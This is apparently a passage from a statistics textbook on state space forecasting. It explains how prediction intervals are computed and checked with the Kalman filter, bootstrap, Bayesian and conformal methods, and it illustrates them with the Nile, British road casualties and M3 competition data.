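A gap in the data widens the interval. Koopman and colleagues illustrate missing data by deleting the Nile flows for 1890 to 1900. They use a smooth trend, but the local level model shows the effect more simply. Its interval for 1901, after the eleven missing years, is ±376. Once the flow for 1901 is available, the interval narrows to ±313 for 1902, then to ±295 for 1903.

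### Models fitted in logarithms

For a model fitted to logarithms, the forecaster calculates the interval on the logarithmic scale and then exponentiates each end. Suppose the forecast for Norwegian road deaths is log 300. The estimated variances give a forecast variance F_t = 0.0102, and so a standard deviation of 0.101, which makes the interval log 300 ± 0.198. On the original scale, the ends are 300e^−0.198 = 246 and 300e^0.198 = 366. The upper end is 66 above the centre and the lower end 54 below it, because equal steps on the logarithmic scale correspond to equal ratios on the original scale.

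The exponential function keeps values in the same order, so the probability between the two ends remains 95 per cent. For the same reason, the transformed centre is the median: deaths are equally likely to be above or below 300. The mean is higher, because the distribution has a longer upper tail. For a normal logarithm with mean m and variance F, the mean on the original scale is

e^(m + F/2).

For Norway, this multiplies the median by e^0.0051 and gives 301.5, a negligible correction. The correction matters for a more volatile series. If F were 0.25, the interval would run from 113 to 799, and the mean would be 340, 13 per cent above the median. About 60 per cent of outcomes would fall below that mean.

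Whether to report the mean or the median as the centre depends on how the forecast will be used. A budget for the year should use the sum of the monthly means, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means. The sum of the medians would be too low. The median is better for a forecast that should be too high as often as it is too low. The ends of the interval are the same in both cases, and multiplying them by the mean correction would be a mistake.

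A symmetric interval on the original scale can be badly wrong. With F = 0.25, treating the standard deviation of 0.5 as half of 300 gives 300 ± 294, which includes values near zero and puts the upper limit about 200 too low.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses estimated variances as if they were the true ones. Rodriguez (2010) explains in *Bootstrapping Unobserved Component Models* that the estimated state then has two errors. The first arises because the filter cannot separate the level from the noise exactly, even with the true variances, and P_t measures this uncertainty. The second is the difference between the filter's estimate and the one it would give with the true variances, which P_t leaves out.

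Leaving out parameter uncertainty matters more for a level than for an observation. The loss from doubling the Nile's signal-to-noise ratio is only 1.3 per cent of F_t but 5 per cent of P_t, which doesn't include the irregular. Rodriguez gives an economic example, using a model that estimates the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation from American data for 1948 to 2003. Actual unemployment was at times outside the filter's 90 per cent interval for that rate, and other economists had taken this as a useful sign of expansions and recessions. When Rodriguez allowed for uncertainty about the parameters, unemployment was inside the interval and no longer gave that sign.

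The formula also treats the regressor's future value, here the petrol price, as known. A forecaster who doesn't add variance for uncertainty in that price should state the assumed price, since the interval applies only if that price is right.

The third omission, often the largest, is uncertainty about the choice of model. For the Nile in 1971, the model with a fixed level and one drop gives an interval of about 599 to 1,101 instead of 517 to 1,080. Each interval assumes that its model is right. Chatfield judges that estimating the parameters usually has a smaller effect than choosing the wrong model or having outliers. The effect of estimating parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but he thinks it could matter when n is below about 50, especially for models with many parameters.

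Results for real series support his warning. In the blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports tests of exponential smoothing models, which are closely related to structural models. Their nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 71 to 87 per cent of the observations not used in estimation. Errors in the variances alone are unlikely to explain so large a shortfall, judging by simulations in which the model is correct.

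### Bootstrap intervals

One way to include parameter uncertainty is to re-estimate the model on many artificial series. Rodriguez and Ruiz (2009), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals in state–space models*, propose a method that also drops the assumption of normal errors. For the local level model it works like this:

1. Estimate the variances and calculate the standardised forecast errors, v_t/√F_t.
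2. Draw errors at random from this collection, with replacement, and use them to build an artificial series of the same length.
3. Estimate the variances again from the artificial series.
4. Use the new variances to forecast from the end of the actual series, and add another randomly drawn error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more, and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values.

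Kent Wall and David Stoffer's earlier bootstrap method, published in 2002, has to run the model backward in time so that every artificial series ends at the same value. The newer method does not run the model backward, so it is simpler and also works for models that have no backward form.

Rodriguez tested the intervals on 1,000 simulated local level series for each case. The table gives the average probability that a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the next observation when all disturbances were normally distributed.

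| Observations | q | Standard interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 94.5% | 93.9% |

One step ahead, the bootstrap did better only for short series with a low signal-to-noise ratio. It did slightly worse in the other cases, probably because its limits depend on the most extreme errors in the sample, and 50 observations provide only one or two in each tail. It had a clearer advantage at longer horizons. With 500 observations, coverage was within half a percentage point of 95 per cent for both methods.

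The standard intervals in the first row were on average only about 1 per cent narrower than they would have been with the true variances. Most of the shortfall in coverage therefore came from variation between series, with some intervals too narrow and others too wide. Making an interval too narrow reduces coverage by more than making it too wide by the same amount increases it. Errors in the Kalman gain also centred some intervals on the wrong value.

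The bootstrap is more useful when the noise is skewed. Rodriguez repeated the test with irregulars that were usually slightly negative and occasionally very large and positive. For 50 observations and q = 0.1, the standard interval still contained 94.1 per cent of observations, but 4.9 per cent fell above it and only 1.0 per cent below. With the bootstrap, 3.1 per cent fell above and 2.7 per cent below. The standard interval was still unbalanced with 500 observations, with 4.5 per cent above it and 0.6 per cent below. A hospital that planned its beds around the upper limit would run short nearly twice as often as intended.

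Rodriguez also applied the methods to quarterly American mortgage data. Two of the five observations he held back fell outside the standard intervals but inside the bootstrap ones. Five observations are too few to show that the wider bootstrap intervals had the right width.

The bootstrap also suits transformed data, because the forecaster can exponentiate each simulated value before finding the percentiles. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for power-transformed time series* (2005) develops a procedure for ARIMA models fitted to logarithms and other power transformations of a series.

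### Bayesian predictive distributions

A Bayesian simulation already draws variances and a state in each round. To include parameter uncertainty in the interval, the computer also draws a next observation from each set and takes the percentiles of those observations. Their variance has two parts:

average of F_t over the draws + variance of the forecasts over the draws.

The standard formula uses a single value of F_t for the first part and omits the second. A small example for the Nile uses three values of q, which the analyst considers equally plausible before seeing the data.

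| q | Probability given the data | Forecast for 1971 | F_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 856 | 21,540 |
| 0.097 | 91% | 798 | 20,600 |
| 1 | 2% | 740 | 22,300 |

The average forecast variance is about 20,700, and the variance of the three forecasts around their average is about 280. Their sum, 20,980, gives an interval of ±284, compared with ±281 from the standard formula. Including every possible q and the uncertainty about the overall scale would widen it a little more. The forecasts for q = 0.01 and q = 1 are 116 apart, but this gap has little effect on the interval because the data make both values improbable and the irregular is large.

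With a spike-and-slab prior, the interval also covers the choice of regressors, but it never covers models that the analyst has not allowed.

### Intervals that a forecaster could have issued

Analysts often plot one-step intervals over the whole history of a series, using variances estimated from all the data. The centre of each interval uses only earlier observations, but its width and the Kalman gain also depend on later ones. Chatfield notes that the resulting errors are therefore not true forecast errors.

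The Nile's fall in 1899 shows the difference. A forecaster at the end of 1898 would have had 28 flows with no clear sign of a moving level. Fitting the local level model to them by maximum likelihood with a diffuse start gives a level variance of zero, so the forecast for 1899 is the average of those flows. Re-estimating after 1899 and again after 1900 still gives zero. The table compares the intervals from these estimates with those from the full series.

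| Year | Flow | Interval with variances from 1871–1970 | Interval with variances from earlier years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 774 | 1,133 ± 281 | 1,098 ± 269 |
| 1900 | 840 | 1,037 ± 281 | 1,087 ± 290 |
| 1901 | 874 | 985 ± 281 | 1,078 ± 299 |

Both methods miss the fall in 1899. By 1901, the filter with full-sample variances has lowered its forecast by nearly 150, while the real-time forecast has fallen by only 20. The real-time error that year is 204, compared with 111 for the full-sample filter. The full-sample filter adapts quickly because its level variance reflects the fall and everything that followed, which no one could have known in 1899. The real-time interval does widen after the miss, because each re-estimation includes the new error.

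Real-time intervals require re-estimating the model at each date, as Orphanides and van Norden did, starting once there are enough observations to fit it. For a long series, re-estimating once a year is usually enough. The regressors and any official statistics that were later revised must also be limited to what was known at each date, with forecasts or assumptions replacing regressor values that were not yet known. Choices such as adding a level shift in 1899 are harder, because the analyst made them after seeing the whole series. Such a shift should be left out until the date when a forecaster would have had reason to add it.

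## Checking the intervals and repairing the model

A forecaster can check past 95 per cent intervals by counting how many observations fell outside them. If the model is right, each interval has a 5 per cent chance of a miss, independent of the others. A hundred intervals should then produce about 5 misses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.2. A correct model gives between 1 and 9 misses about 97 per cent of the time.

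The local level model passes this check on the Nile data. With variances estimated from the whole series, 4 of the 99 flows from 1872 to 1970 fell outside their intervals: 813 in 1877, 774 in 1899, 456 in 1913 and 1,120 in 1916.

An acceptable number of misses is weak evidence that the intervals have the right coverage, however. Intervals that cover only 90 per cent of observations will produce 9 or fewer misses in 100 about 45 per cent of the time.

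### Scattered misses and narrow intervals

Peter Christoffersen argued in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) that the misses must also be unpredictable. Five misses in 100 months is the right number, but if they come in five successive months, the intervals were too narrow just when the forecaster needed them. His test compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance of a miss after a hit. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting the two chances differ, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. The statistic is 23.5 for five successive misses in the middle of 100 months, and 0.5 for five misses with no two in a row.

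The Nile forecasts pass Christoffersen's test because no two misses fall in neighbouring years. But all four misses came in the first 45 years, and a correct model would have none in the last 54 only about 6 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁴). The test compares only neighbouring periods, so it can't detect a slow change of this kind.

Width matters too, since very wide intervals rarely miss but are of little use. The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For a 95 per cent interval it is

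width + 40 × (distance by which the observation falls outside),

and lower is better. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the score and saves 40 whenever the observation lies above the limit. The cost and the expected saving balance when the chance of lying above is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, so the correct limits have the lowest expected score.

In 1899 the Nile's interval ran from 852 to 1,414, and the flow was 78 below it, which gives a score of about 3,700. The average score over the 99 years is 697. A fixed interval of 919 ± 332, based on the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, has only 3 misses but a worse average score of 768, because it is wider. It also hides a pattern, since 26 of the 28 flows before 1899 lie above its centre, compared with 17 of the 72 from 1899 on.

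### The probability integral transform

Counting misses uses only the two ends of each forecast distribution. The probability integral transform uses all of it, by recording the probability that the model gave to a value at or below the one that occurred:

u_t = Φ(v_t/√F_t),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. An observation exactly at its forecast has u_t = 0.5, and the Nile's low flow of 1913 has u_t = 0.003. If the model is right, these values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be roughly flat.

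The shape of the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram helps to diagnose problems with the forecast intervals. A U shape means that too many observations fell far from the forecast, so the intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If the bars rise from left to right, the observations tended to be above the forecasts. Heavy tails produce a hump with extra values at both extremes.

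For the Nile, the four quarters of the range contain 27, 22, 30 and 20 values. About 25 are expected in each, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the histogram is acceptably flat. However, the histogram ignores the order of the observations, so it can be flat even when the errors are strongly dependent over time.

### Three tests on the standardised forecast errors

If the model is right, the standardised forecast errors v_t/√F_t are independent, have constant variance and follow a normal distribution. Commandeur and colleagues rank these properties in that order of importance.

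**Independence.** The Ljung–Box statistic combines the correlations r_j between errors j periods apart, for j from 1 to k:

Q(k) = n(n + 2) Σ r_j²/(n − j).

An analyst compares the test statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has k − w + 1 degrees of freedom, where w is the number of estimated variances. The degrees of freedom fall as w rises because estimation has already removed some of the correlation. For k = 15, the 5 per cent critical value is 25.0 with one estimated variance, 23.7 with two and 22.4 with three.

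The statistic H(h) tests whether the errors have constant variance. It is the sum of the last h squared errors divided by the sum of the first h, where h is about a third of the length of the series. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst uses its reciprocal. With h = 64, a ratio above about 1.67 is significant.

**Normality.** The skewness S measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution. The kurtosis κ measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a normal distribution. The test combines them:

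N = n[S²/6 + (κ − 3)²/24].

A value above 5.99 is significant.

Dependence between errors is the most damaging problem because it means the forecast leaves out usable information. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.7, as in the fixed-level model of the British drivers data, using the last error in the forecast could make the next interval 28 per cent narrower. Without this correction, observations also fall outside their intervals in clusters. When one observation lies exactly on the upper limit, the next has about a 20 per cent chance of falling outside its interval.

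When the variance changes over time, average coverage can be almost right even though every interval is too wide or too narrow. Suppose the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 in calm years and 1.2 in turbulent years, and there are equally many of both. The 95 per cent intervals then contain the outcome in 99 per cent of calm years and 90 per cent of turbulent ones.

Heavy tails hardly affect the coverage of a 95 per cent interval but can make intervals at higher levels far too narrow. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the right variance, the usual 95 per cent interval covers 94.7 per cent of outcomes, but a 99.9 per cent interval misses eight times as often as it should. Skewness makes misses more common on one side.

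Passing these tests means little for a short series. The local level model for Norwegian road deaths passes all three in Commandeur and Koopman's analysis, but with 34 years of data the variance ratio is significant only above 3.28, so the errors' standard deviation could change by a factor of 1.8 and the model would still pass.

### The British drivers, model by model

The drivers series shows how an analyst can use the tests to choose the next model. Commandeur and Koopman (2007), in *The local level model with seasonal*, continue the sequence that began with a fixed level, and Josheski adds the petrol price and the seat belt law. The forecast standard deviations in the table are calculated from the estimated variances and assume that the seasonal pattern and coefficients are known.

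| Model | Forecast standard deviation | Q(15) | Critical value of Q | Correlation at lag 12 | Variance ratio H | Normality N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 0.17 | 415.2 | 25.0 | 0.68 | 2.06 | 0.7 |
| Moving level | 0.13 | 105.4 | 23.7 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 13.2 |
| Moving level and slope | 0.13 | 100.6 | 22.4 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 14.9 |
| Fixed level, fixed seasonal | 0.13 | 751.6 | 25.0 | 0.43 | 3.40 | 2.0 |
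| Moving level, moving seasonal | 0.08 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 5.3 |
| Moving level, fixed seasonal, petrol price and law | 0.07 | 16.9 (10 lags) | 16.9 | | 0.91 | 2.5 |

Letting the level move corrects the variance ratio and removes most of the dependence. The main remaining problem is the correlation of 0.54 at lag 12, a clear sign that the model lacks a seasonal component. Casualties in December are on average about 27 per cent higher than in January, after allowing for petrol prices and the law. Without a seasonal component, the forecast for January is close to December's figure, so the January figure falls nearly two standard deviations below the forecast. These regular large errors are probably also much of the reason the model fails the normality test.

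Adding a slope changes almost nothing, because it can't reproduce a yearly pattern. Adding a seasonal pattern to a fixed level makes Q worse, raising it from 415 to 752. With the seasonal variation gone, a larger share of each error comes from the slow changes in casualties that a fixed level can't follow.

The series needs both a moving level and a seasonal component. With both, the model passes all three tests, and its forecast standard deviation is about 40 per cent lower than with a moving level alone. The estimated variance of the seasonal disturbance is almost zero, so fixing the seasonal pattern gives nearly the same test results with one fewer variance to estimate.

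Regressors can't replace a missing seasonal component. With a moving level and no seasonal, Josheski's Q(15) is 106.5 after adding the petrol price alone and 111.5 after adding the law alone. Omitting the seasonal also distorts the estimated effect of the law, giving a fall of 32 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in the full model. February is normally a safer month than January, and without a seasonal component the estimated effect of the law includes that difference.

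The last model has a Q(10) of 16.89, which just passes under Commandeur and Koopman's rule, with 9 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 16.92. Josheski's output also deducts the two regression coefficients, which leaves 7 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.018, so the model fails. Coefficients on outside regressors don't normally require a deduction, so 9 is the better choice. But the p-value is still only about 0.05, so the analyst should look at the individual correlations and watch new errors for the same pattern.

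### One odd observation or a lasting shift

A large forecast error shows that something unusual happened, but not what it was. The Nile's flow was 2.5 standard deviations below its forecast in 1899 and 2.8 below in 1913, and only later flows show that the two events were different.

Harvey and Koopman (1992), in *Diagnostic Checking of Unobserved-Components Time Series Models*, developed a way to use that later evidence. Their auxiliary residuals are smoothed estimates of the irregular and of the state disturbances, each divided by its standard deviation. In the local level model, the two estimates are

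ε̂_t = σ²_ε(v_t/F_t − K_t r_t) and ξ̂_t = σ²_ξ r_t,

where r_t is the running sum of later forecast errors from the smoothing step. If later flows stay below their forecasts, r_t is negative. That makes a low flow look less like noise and more like a fall in the level. If later flows return to normal, the irregular gets most of the error.

| Flow | Standardised forecast error | Irregular residual | Level residual |
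|---|---|---|---|
| 774 in 1899 | −2.50 | −1.57 | −3.23 |
| 456 in 1913 | −2.79 | −3.04 | −1.01 |

The level residual in each row refers to the change in level from the year before. Commandeur and colleagues explain that an analyst can read each residual as a t-test with limits of ±1.96. The 1899 flow is therefore a sign of a lasting fall, while 1913 is a single odd year.

SAS's *The UCM Procedure* finds the same break with an automatic search, estimating a shift of −316 in 1899 (standard error 98, p-value 0.0012). The p-value would be right if the analyst had named 1899 in advance, but a search over 99 possible dates has up to a 12 per cent chance of finding a shift this large when there is none. The case for a real break is stronger because work on a dam near Aswan started that year, which SAS suggests as a possible cause.

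A single break also affects neighbouring residuals. The Nile's level residuals are −2.64 for 1897, −2.58 for 1898 and −2.09 for 1900, all outside the limits. Koopman shows in his thesis that such residuals are correlated even when the model is correct. For the Nile, the correlation between neighbouring level residuals is 0.73. An analyst should therefore mark only the largest residual in a cluster as a break, and has to correct the normality test before applying it to them.

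The method also works on the drivers series. Koopman fitted a model without the seat belt law to the months from July 1975 to December 1984. For February 1983 the level residual was −4.46 and the irregular residual −2.84, which suggests a lasting fall. December 1981 also had a large forecast error, −3.28, but its level residual was only −1.76. That month was very cold, so it may plausibly be an outlier.

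Koopman then tested the method on 1,000 simulated series of 150 observations, with q = 0.5. When the series contained one large outlier, the test rejected normality for the irregular residuals in 97 per cent of them and for the level residuals in 26 per cent. When they contained a level shift instead, the figures were 27 and 94 per cent. At q = 2, the test on the level residuals detected only 47 per cent of the shifts, because large ordinary movements in the level can hide a break.

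When a forecast error first occurs, the residuals can't separate the two causes. For the latest observation, the irregular and level residuals both equal the standardised forecast error, so at the end of 1899 both were −2.50. A year later, the 1899 residuals were −2.06 for the irregular and −2.83 for the level. After the 1914 observation, the 1913 residuals were −2.83 for the irregular and −1.94 for the level. One more observation gives a useful hint about the cause, but a forecaster who has to act at once needs outside information.

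### Choosing a repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation at lag 12 in monthly data or lag 4 in quarterly data | missing seasonal component | add one, and let it change if necessary |
| Correlation at lag 1, or long runs of errors with the same sign | level too rigid, or a missing slope or regressor | free the level variance, or add the missing term |
| One large irregular residual | recording error, strike or freak weather | pulse variable for that date |
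| One large level residual, with later data staying at the new level | break in the level | level-shift variable |
| Late errors larger or smaller than early ones | changing variance | logarithms, separate variances by period, or a variance that changes over time |
| Too many extreme errors at scattered dates | heavy tails | Student t irregular, or limits from past errors |
| Small whole numbers, or intervals that include negative values | count data | Poisson model for the observations |

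It is best to make one repair at a time and refit the model after each. Koopman did this with British spirits consumption from 1870 to 1930, using income and the price of spirits as regressors. The level residuals showed a fall in 1909, which he estimated at about 9 per cent. After he included this fall in the model, 1918 stood out as an outlier, and then 1915. The historical record supports this result, since the 1909 budget raised taxes on spirits and the figures for 1915 to 1919 were estimates based on consumption in the British Army.

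Each repair also changes the estimated variances, so *Detecting shocks* (1997) measures the effect of an outlier or break by how much it changes each variance. For example, the drop that Pelagatti added to the Nile model accounted for almost all of the level variance.

Repairing one fault can also expose another. In Josheski's results, a model of quarterly British inflation from 1950 to 2001, with a moving level and a seasonal component, has N = 182. Adding pulses for two quarters, one in 1975 and one in 1979, cuts N to 0.06. But Q(15) rises from 16.0 to 29.9, and the model now fails that test, probably because the two extreme errors had hidden the correlation among the others. The variance ratio only falls from 0.37 to 0.36. The late errors therefore have just 60 per cent of the standard deviation of the early ones, which would make intervals for 2002 too wide.

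When the variance changes at a known date, the analyst can estimate separate irregular variances for the periods before and after it. For gradual changes, Commandeur and colleagues describe stochastic volatility models, in which the logarithm of the variance is a hidden quantity that changes over time. In these models, the interval widens after a run of large errors.

The Kalman filter does not give exact answers with stochastic volatility, Student t noise or Poisson counts, so the software has to use simulation. The extra work is worthwhile for small counts. If a town averages 3 road deaths a month, the normal formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 3 ± 3.4, or −0.4 to 6.4. No month can fall below the lower limit, and 3.4 per cent of months lie above the upper one. Because counts are whole numbers, a Poisson interval can rarely contain exactly 95 per cent of months. Here, the interval from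 0 to 6 contains 96.6 per cent and the interval from 0 to 7 contains 98.8 per cent.

Pulses should be used sparingly. Adding one for every large error shrinks the estimated irregular variance and makes the intervals too narrow, because similar shocks will happen again. If outliers occur every few years for no known reason, a heavy-tailed distribution for the irregular describes future shocks better than separate pulses do.

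### Adjusting the width from past misses

When the cause of poor coverage is unclear, a forecaster can adjust the intervals directly. Conformal prediction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with one taken from past errors. The Nile series has 99 standardised errors, and the fifth largest in absolute value is 1.89. Using this as the multiplier narrows the interval for 1971 from 798 ± 281 to 798 ± 272. If all orderings of the errors were equally likely, the next standardised error would exceed the multiplier in absolute value at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

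Time series often break that condition, because their errors change over time. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal methods in 2021 to deal with this. One simple version changes the multiplier c_t after every observation:

c_{t+1} = c_t + γ(m_t − 0.05),

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.1, a miss raises the multiplier by 0.095 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen hits cancel one miss. Adding up the changes over T periods gives

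miss rate − 0.05 = (c_{T+1} − c_1)/(γT).

If the standardised errors never exceed some limit B, the multiplier can't drift far outside the range from 0 to B. The right-hand side then shrinks to zero as T grows, and long-run coverage approaches 95 per cent even if the model is wrong.

This guarantee is almost useless for a short series. With B = 4 and γ = 0.1, the miss rate could differ from 5 per cent by up to 41 percentage points after 100 periods and by up to 4 points after 1,000. In practice the rule usually does much better. Starting with a multiplier of 1.96 in 1872, it produces the same four misses for the Nile and ends with a multiplier of 1.865, so the interval for 1971 is ± 268. A larger γ would strengthen the guarantee, but the interval would widen sharply after every miss.

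The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, so intervals that are too narrow every winter and too wide every summer can satisfy it. Adjusting the width doesn't correct the forecast at the centre of the interval. In the drivers model without a seasonal component, the rule would widen the intervals in every month to make up for large errors in January.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Michael Jordan and Ryan Tibshirani extended the argument to other running corrections in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025). One adds a fraction of each new error to a correction for the next forecast, which drives the average error towards zero. It can remove a steady bias but not a seasonal one. Adaptive adjustment is therefore most useful after the other repairs, for a series with hundreds of observations and a variance that changes in ways the model doesn't describe.

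### Testing on data the model has not used

All the Nile checks above used variances estimated from the same flows, which makes the results look better than they should. In the local level model, estimating the overall scale makes the average squared standardised error exactly 1, even if the model is badly wrong. The intervals can therefore hardly be too narrow on average over the data used to estimate the scale, so in-sample coverage near 95 per cent is weak evidence that the model is right.

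An interval's coverage can be much lower on new data than on the data used to fit the model. A fixed level fitted to the Nile flows through 1898 gave an interval of 1,098 ± 269, which contains 25 of the 28 flows used to fit it. The same interval would have contained only 41 of the next 72 flows.

A correct model fails at least one of three independent tests at the 5 per cent level about 14 per cent of the time, so some repairs respond to chance rather than to a fault in the model. If an analyst keeps changing the model until it passes, the tests can no longer serve as an independent check, because passing them was the condition for stopping.

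To test the intervals on data that did not influence the choice of model, the analyst sets aside the last part of the series before choosing it. The analyst selects the components and repairs using the earlier part, then computes one-step-ahead forecast intervals for the later part, re-estimating the variances only from data available when each forecast is made. Misses, interval scores and the probability integral transform from the later part provide a fair test if the analyst runs it only once. If the results lead to another repair, the repaired model can be tested only on newer observations.

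## How well these models forecast

Across hundreds or thousands of real series, structural models and their equivalents forecast about as accurately as ARIMA models, and their prediction intervals are usually too narrow. Much of the evidence is indirect because the largest tests used exponential smoothing rather than structural models. Exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as a local level or local linear trend model once the Kalman gain has become constant. In forecasting competitions, the organisers hold back the last few values of each series, and every method forecasts them from the same starting date.

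### Early comparisons and the M1 competition

Harvey and Todd (1983), in *Forecasting economic time series with structural and Box-Jenkins models*, made an early direct comparison of the two kinds of model on British economic data, but their case study covered too few series to rank them. Andrews (1994), in *Forecasting Performance of Structural Time Series Models*, compared structural models with four methods of similar complexity on 111 business and economic series. The structural models did well on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, especially at long horizons and on seasonal series. Andrews ranked them among the most accurate of the more complex methods.

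The first of the "M" competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis, gave a less favourable result. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on 1,001 series, though the slowest methods, including Box–Jenkins, ran on a subsample of 111. The methods forecast the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series.

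One entry, listed as "Bayesian forecasting", was a structural model that followed Harrison and Stevens and applied a Kalman filter to a level, a trend and a seasonal component in logarithms. At each date the program gave a prior probability of about 89 per cent to no change, 9 per cent to a single odd observation, and just under 1 per cent each to a shift in the level and a shift in the slope. The forecasters did not estimate the disturbance variances from the data. They fixed the sizes of the shifts in advance and chose only a range for the noise after looking at each series.

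On yearly series, Bayesian forecasting and Box–Jenkins both did about as well as simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend. Both did worse than Holt's method, the exponential smoothing equivalent of the local linear trend. On monthly series, both did relatively worse than simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, which is close to a local level model with a fixed seasonal pattern. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that some of the more sophisticated methods extrapolated too much trend. Bayesian forecasting took about five minutes of a person's time per series, compared with more than an hour for Box–Jenkins.

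Exponential smoothing did less well on American economic data. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* tested it on 215 monthly series from 1959 to 1996, at three horizons, against autoregressions, neural networks and another non-linear model. Every forecast used only data from before its date. The best single method was to test whether to difference the series, then fit an autoregression, which predicts a series from its recent values. A likely reason is that many economic series have momentum, which an autoregression can represent but a local level model can't. Combining the autoregression's forecasts with those from the other methods improved accuracy further.

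### The M3 competition

The M3 competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues reran the main methods on these series with current software in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023). The table gives the methods' symmetric percentage errors, with each error measured as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Series | Number | Periods ahead | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Theta | Bayesian extension |
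|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 1–6 | 17.00 | 17.12 | 16.75 | 15.18 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 1–8 | 9.68 | 10.00 | 9.20 | 8.87 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 1–18 | 14.14 | 14.98 | 13.86 | 13.77 |
| Other | 174 | 1–8 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.92 | 4.25 |
| All | 3,003 | | 13.07 | 13.58 | 12.79 | 12.29 |

Exponential smoothing beat ARIMA in every group, but by only about 4 per cent overall. Averaging the two forecasts gave an error of 12.82, lower than either alone. The software chose both models automatically for each series, and its exponential smoothing options include multiplicative forms with no exact counterpart among linear structural models. The results are therefore a guide to how the family performs, but they don't test any particular structural model.

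The Theta method, which won the original competition, is also related to the local level model. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed in 2003 that its forecasts equal those of simple exponential smoothing plus a fixed drift of half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space models* (Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2016) develops the connection further. Halving the slope crudely damps the trend, and its success fits the suspicion from M1 that many methods extrapolate too much trend.

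The last column shows results for Smyl and colleagues' own model, an extension of exponential smoothing that they fit by Bayesian simulation. Its trend can grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential curve. It is the most accurate model in every row, but it took about six minutes per series, compared with 0.3 seconds for ordinary exponential smoothing. Researchers have used the M3 series to develop forecasting methods for more than twenty years, so small advantages on these series may not carry over to new data.

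### Does a varying slope help?

Inder and Snyder (1997) tested this in *Trend Stability and Structural Change*, a Monash University study, using the 51 non-seasonal series in the M1 subsample. They fitted the exponential smoothing form of the local linear trend, once with a varying slope and once with a fixed one. They also fitted a straight line, with and without autocorrelated errors. The table gives the median percentage error.

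| Periods ahead | Series | Varying slope | Fixed slope | Straight line, autocorrelated errors | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 31 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 17 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| 18 | 17 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

Letting the level vary cuts the one-step error by more than half compared with a straight line. Letting the slope vary as well makes no consistent difference. One period ahead, the varying slope was more accurate for 14 series, the fixed slope for 14, and the two tied for 23. Four periods ahead, the varying slope was more accurate for 17 series and the fixed slope for 11, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

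Most of the ties arose because the slope's variance was estimated as zero, which made the two models the same. Some of these zeros may be false, because Inder and Snyder estimated the starting level and slope along with the other parameters, which produces false zeros more often than a diffuse start does. Using medians also favours the varying slope, because its main danger is an occasional wildly wrong forecast, which barely affects a median.

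At long horizons only the 17 monthly series remain, and the details of fitting affect the error more than the choice between a varying and a fixed slope. For Holt's method at 18 months, the M1 organisers reported a median error of 17.0 per cent, but Inder and Snyder got 24.4 per cent from the same method and data. Inder and Snyder could not explain the gap, which is ten times the difference in error between the varying and the fixed slope.

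They advised routinely trying the fixed slope, since it forecasts about as well and has one fewer parameter to estimate.

### How often the intervals contain the outcome

The M3 results confirm Hyndman's finding that exponential smoothing intervals are too narrow. Smyl and colleagues report how often the M3 outcomes fell below various percentiles of the forecast, and we can calculate the coverage of 90 and 98 per cent intervals from these frequencies. The table gives results for automatic exponential smoothing, averaged over all horizons.

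| Series | Inside 90% interval | Above it | Below it | Inside 98% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79.2% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 87.9% |
| Quarterly | 81.5% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 91.8% |
| Monthly | 87.1% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 95.4% |
| Other | 88.4% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 96.0% |
| All | 85.4% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 94.1% |

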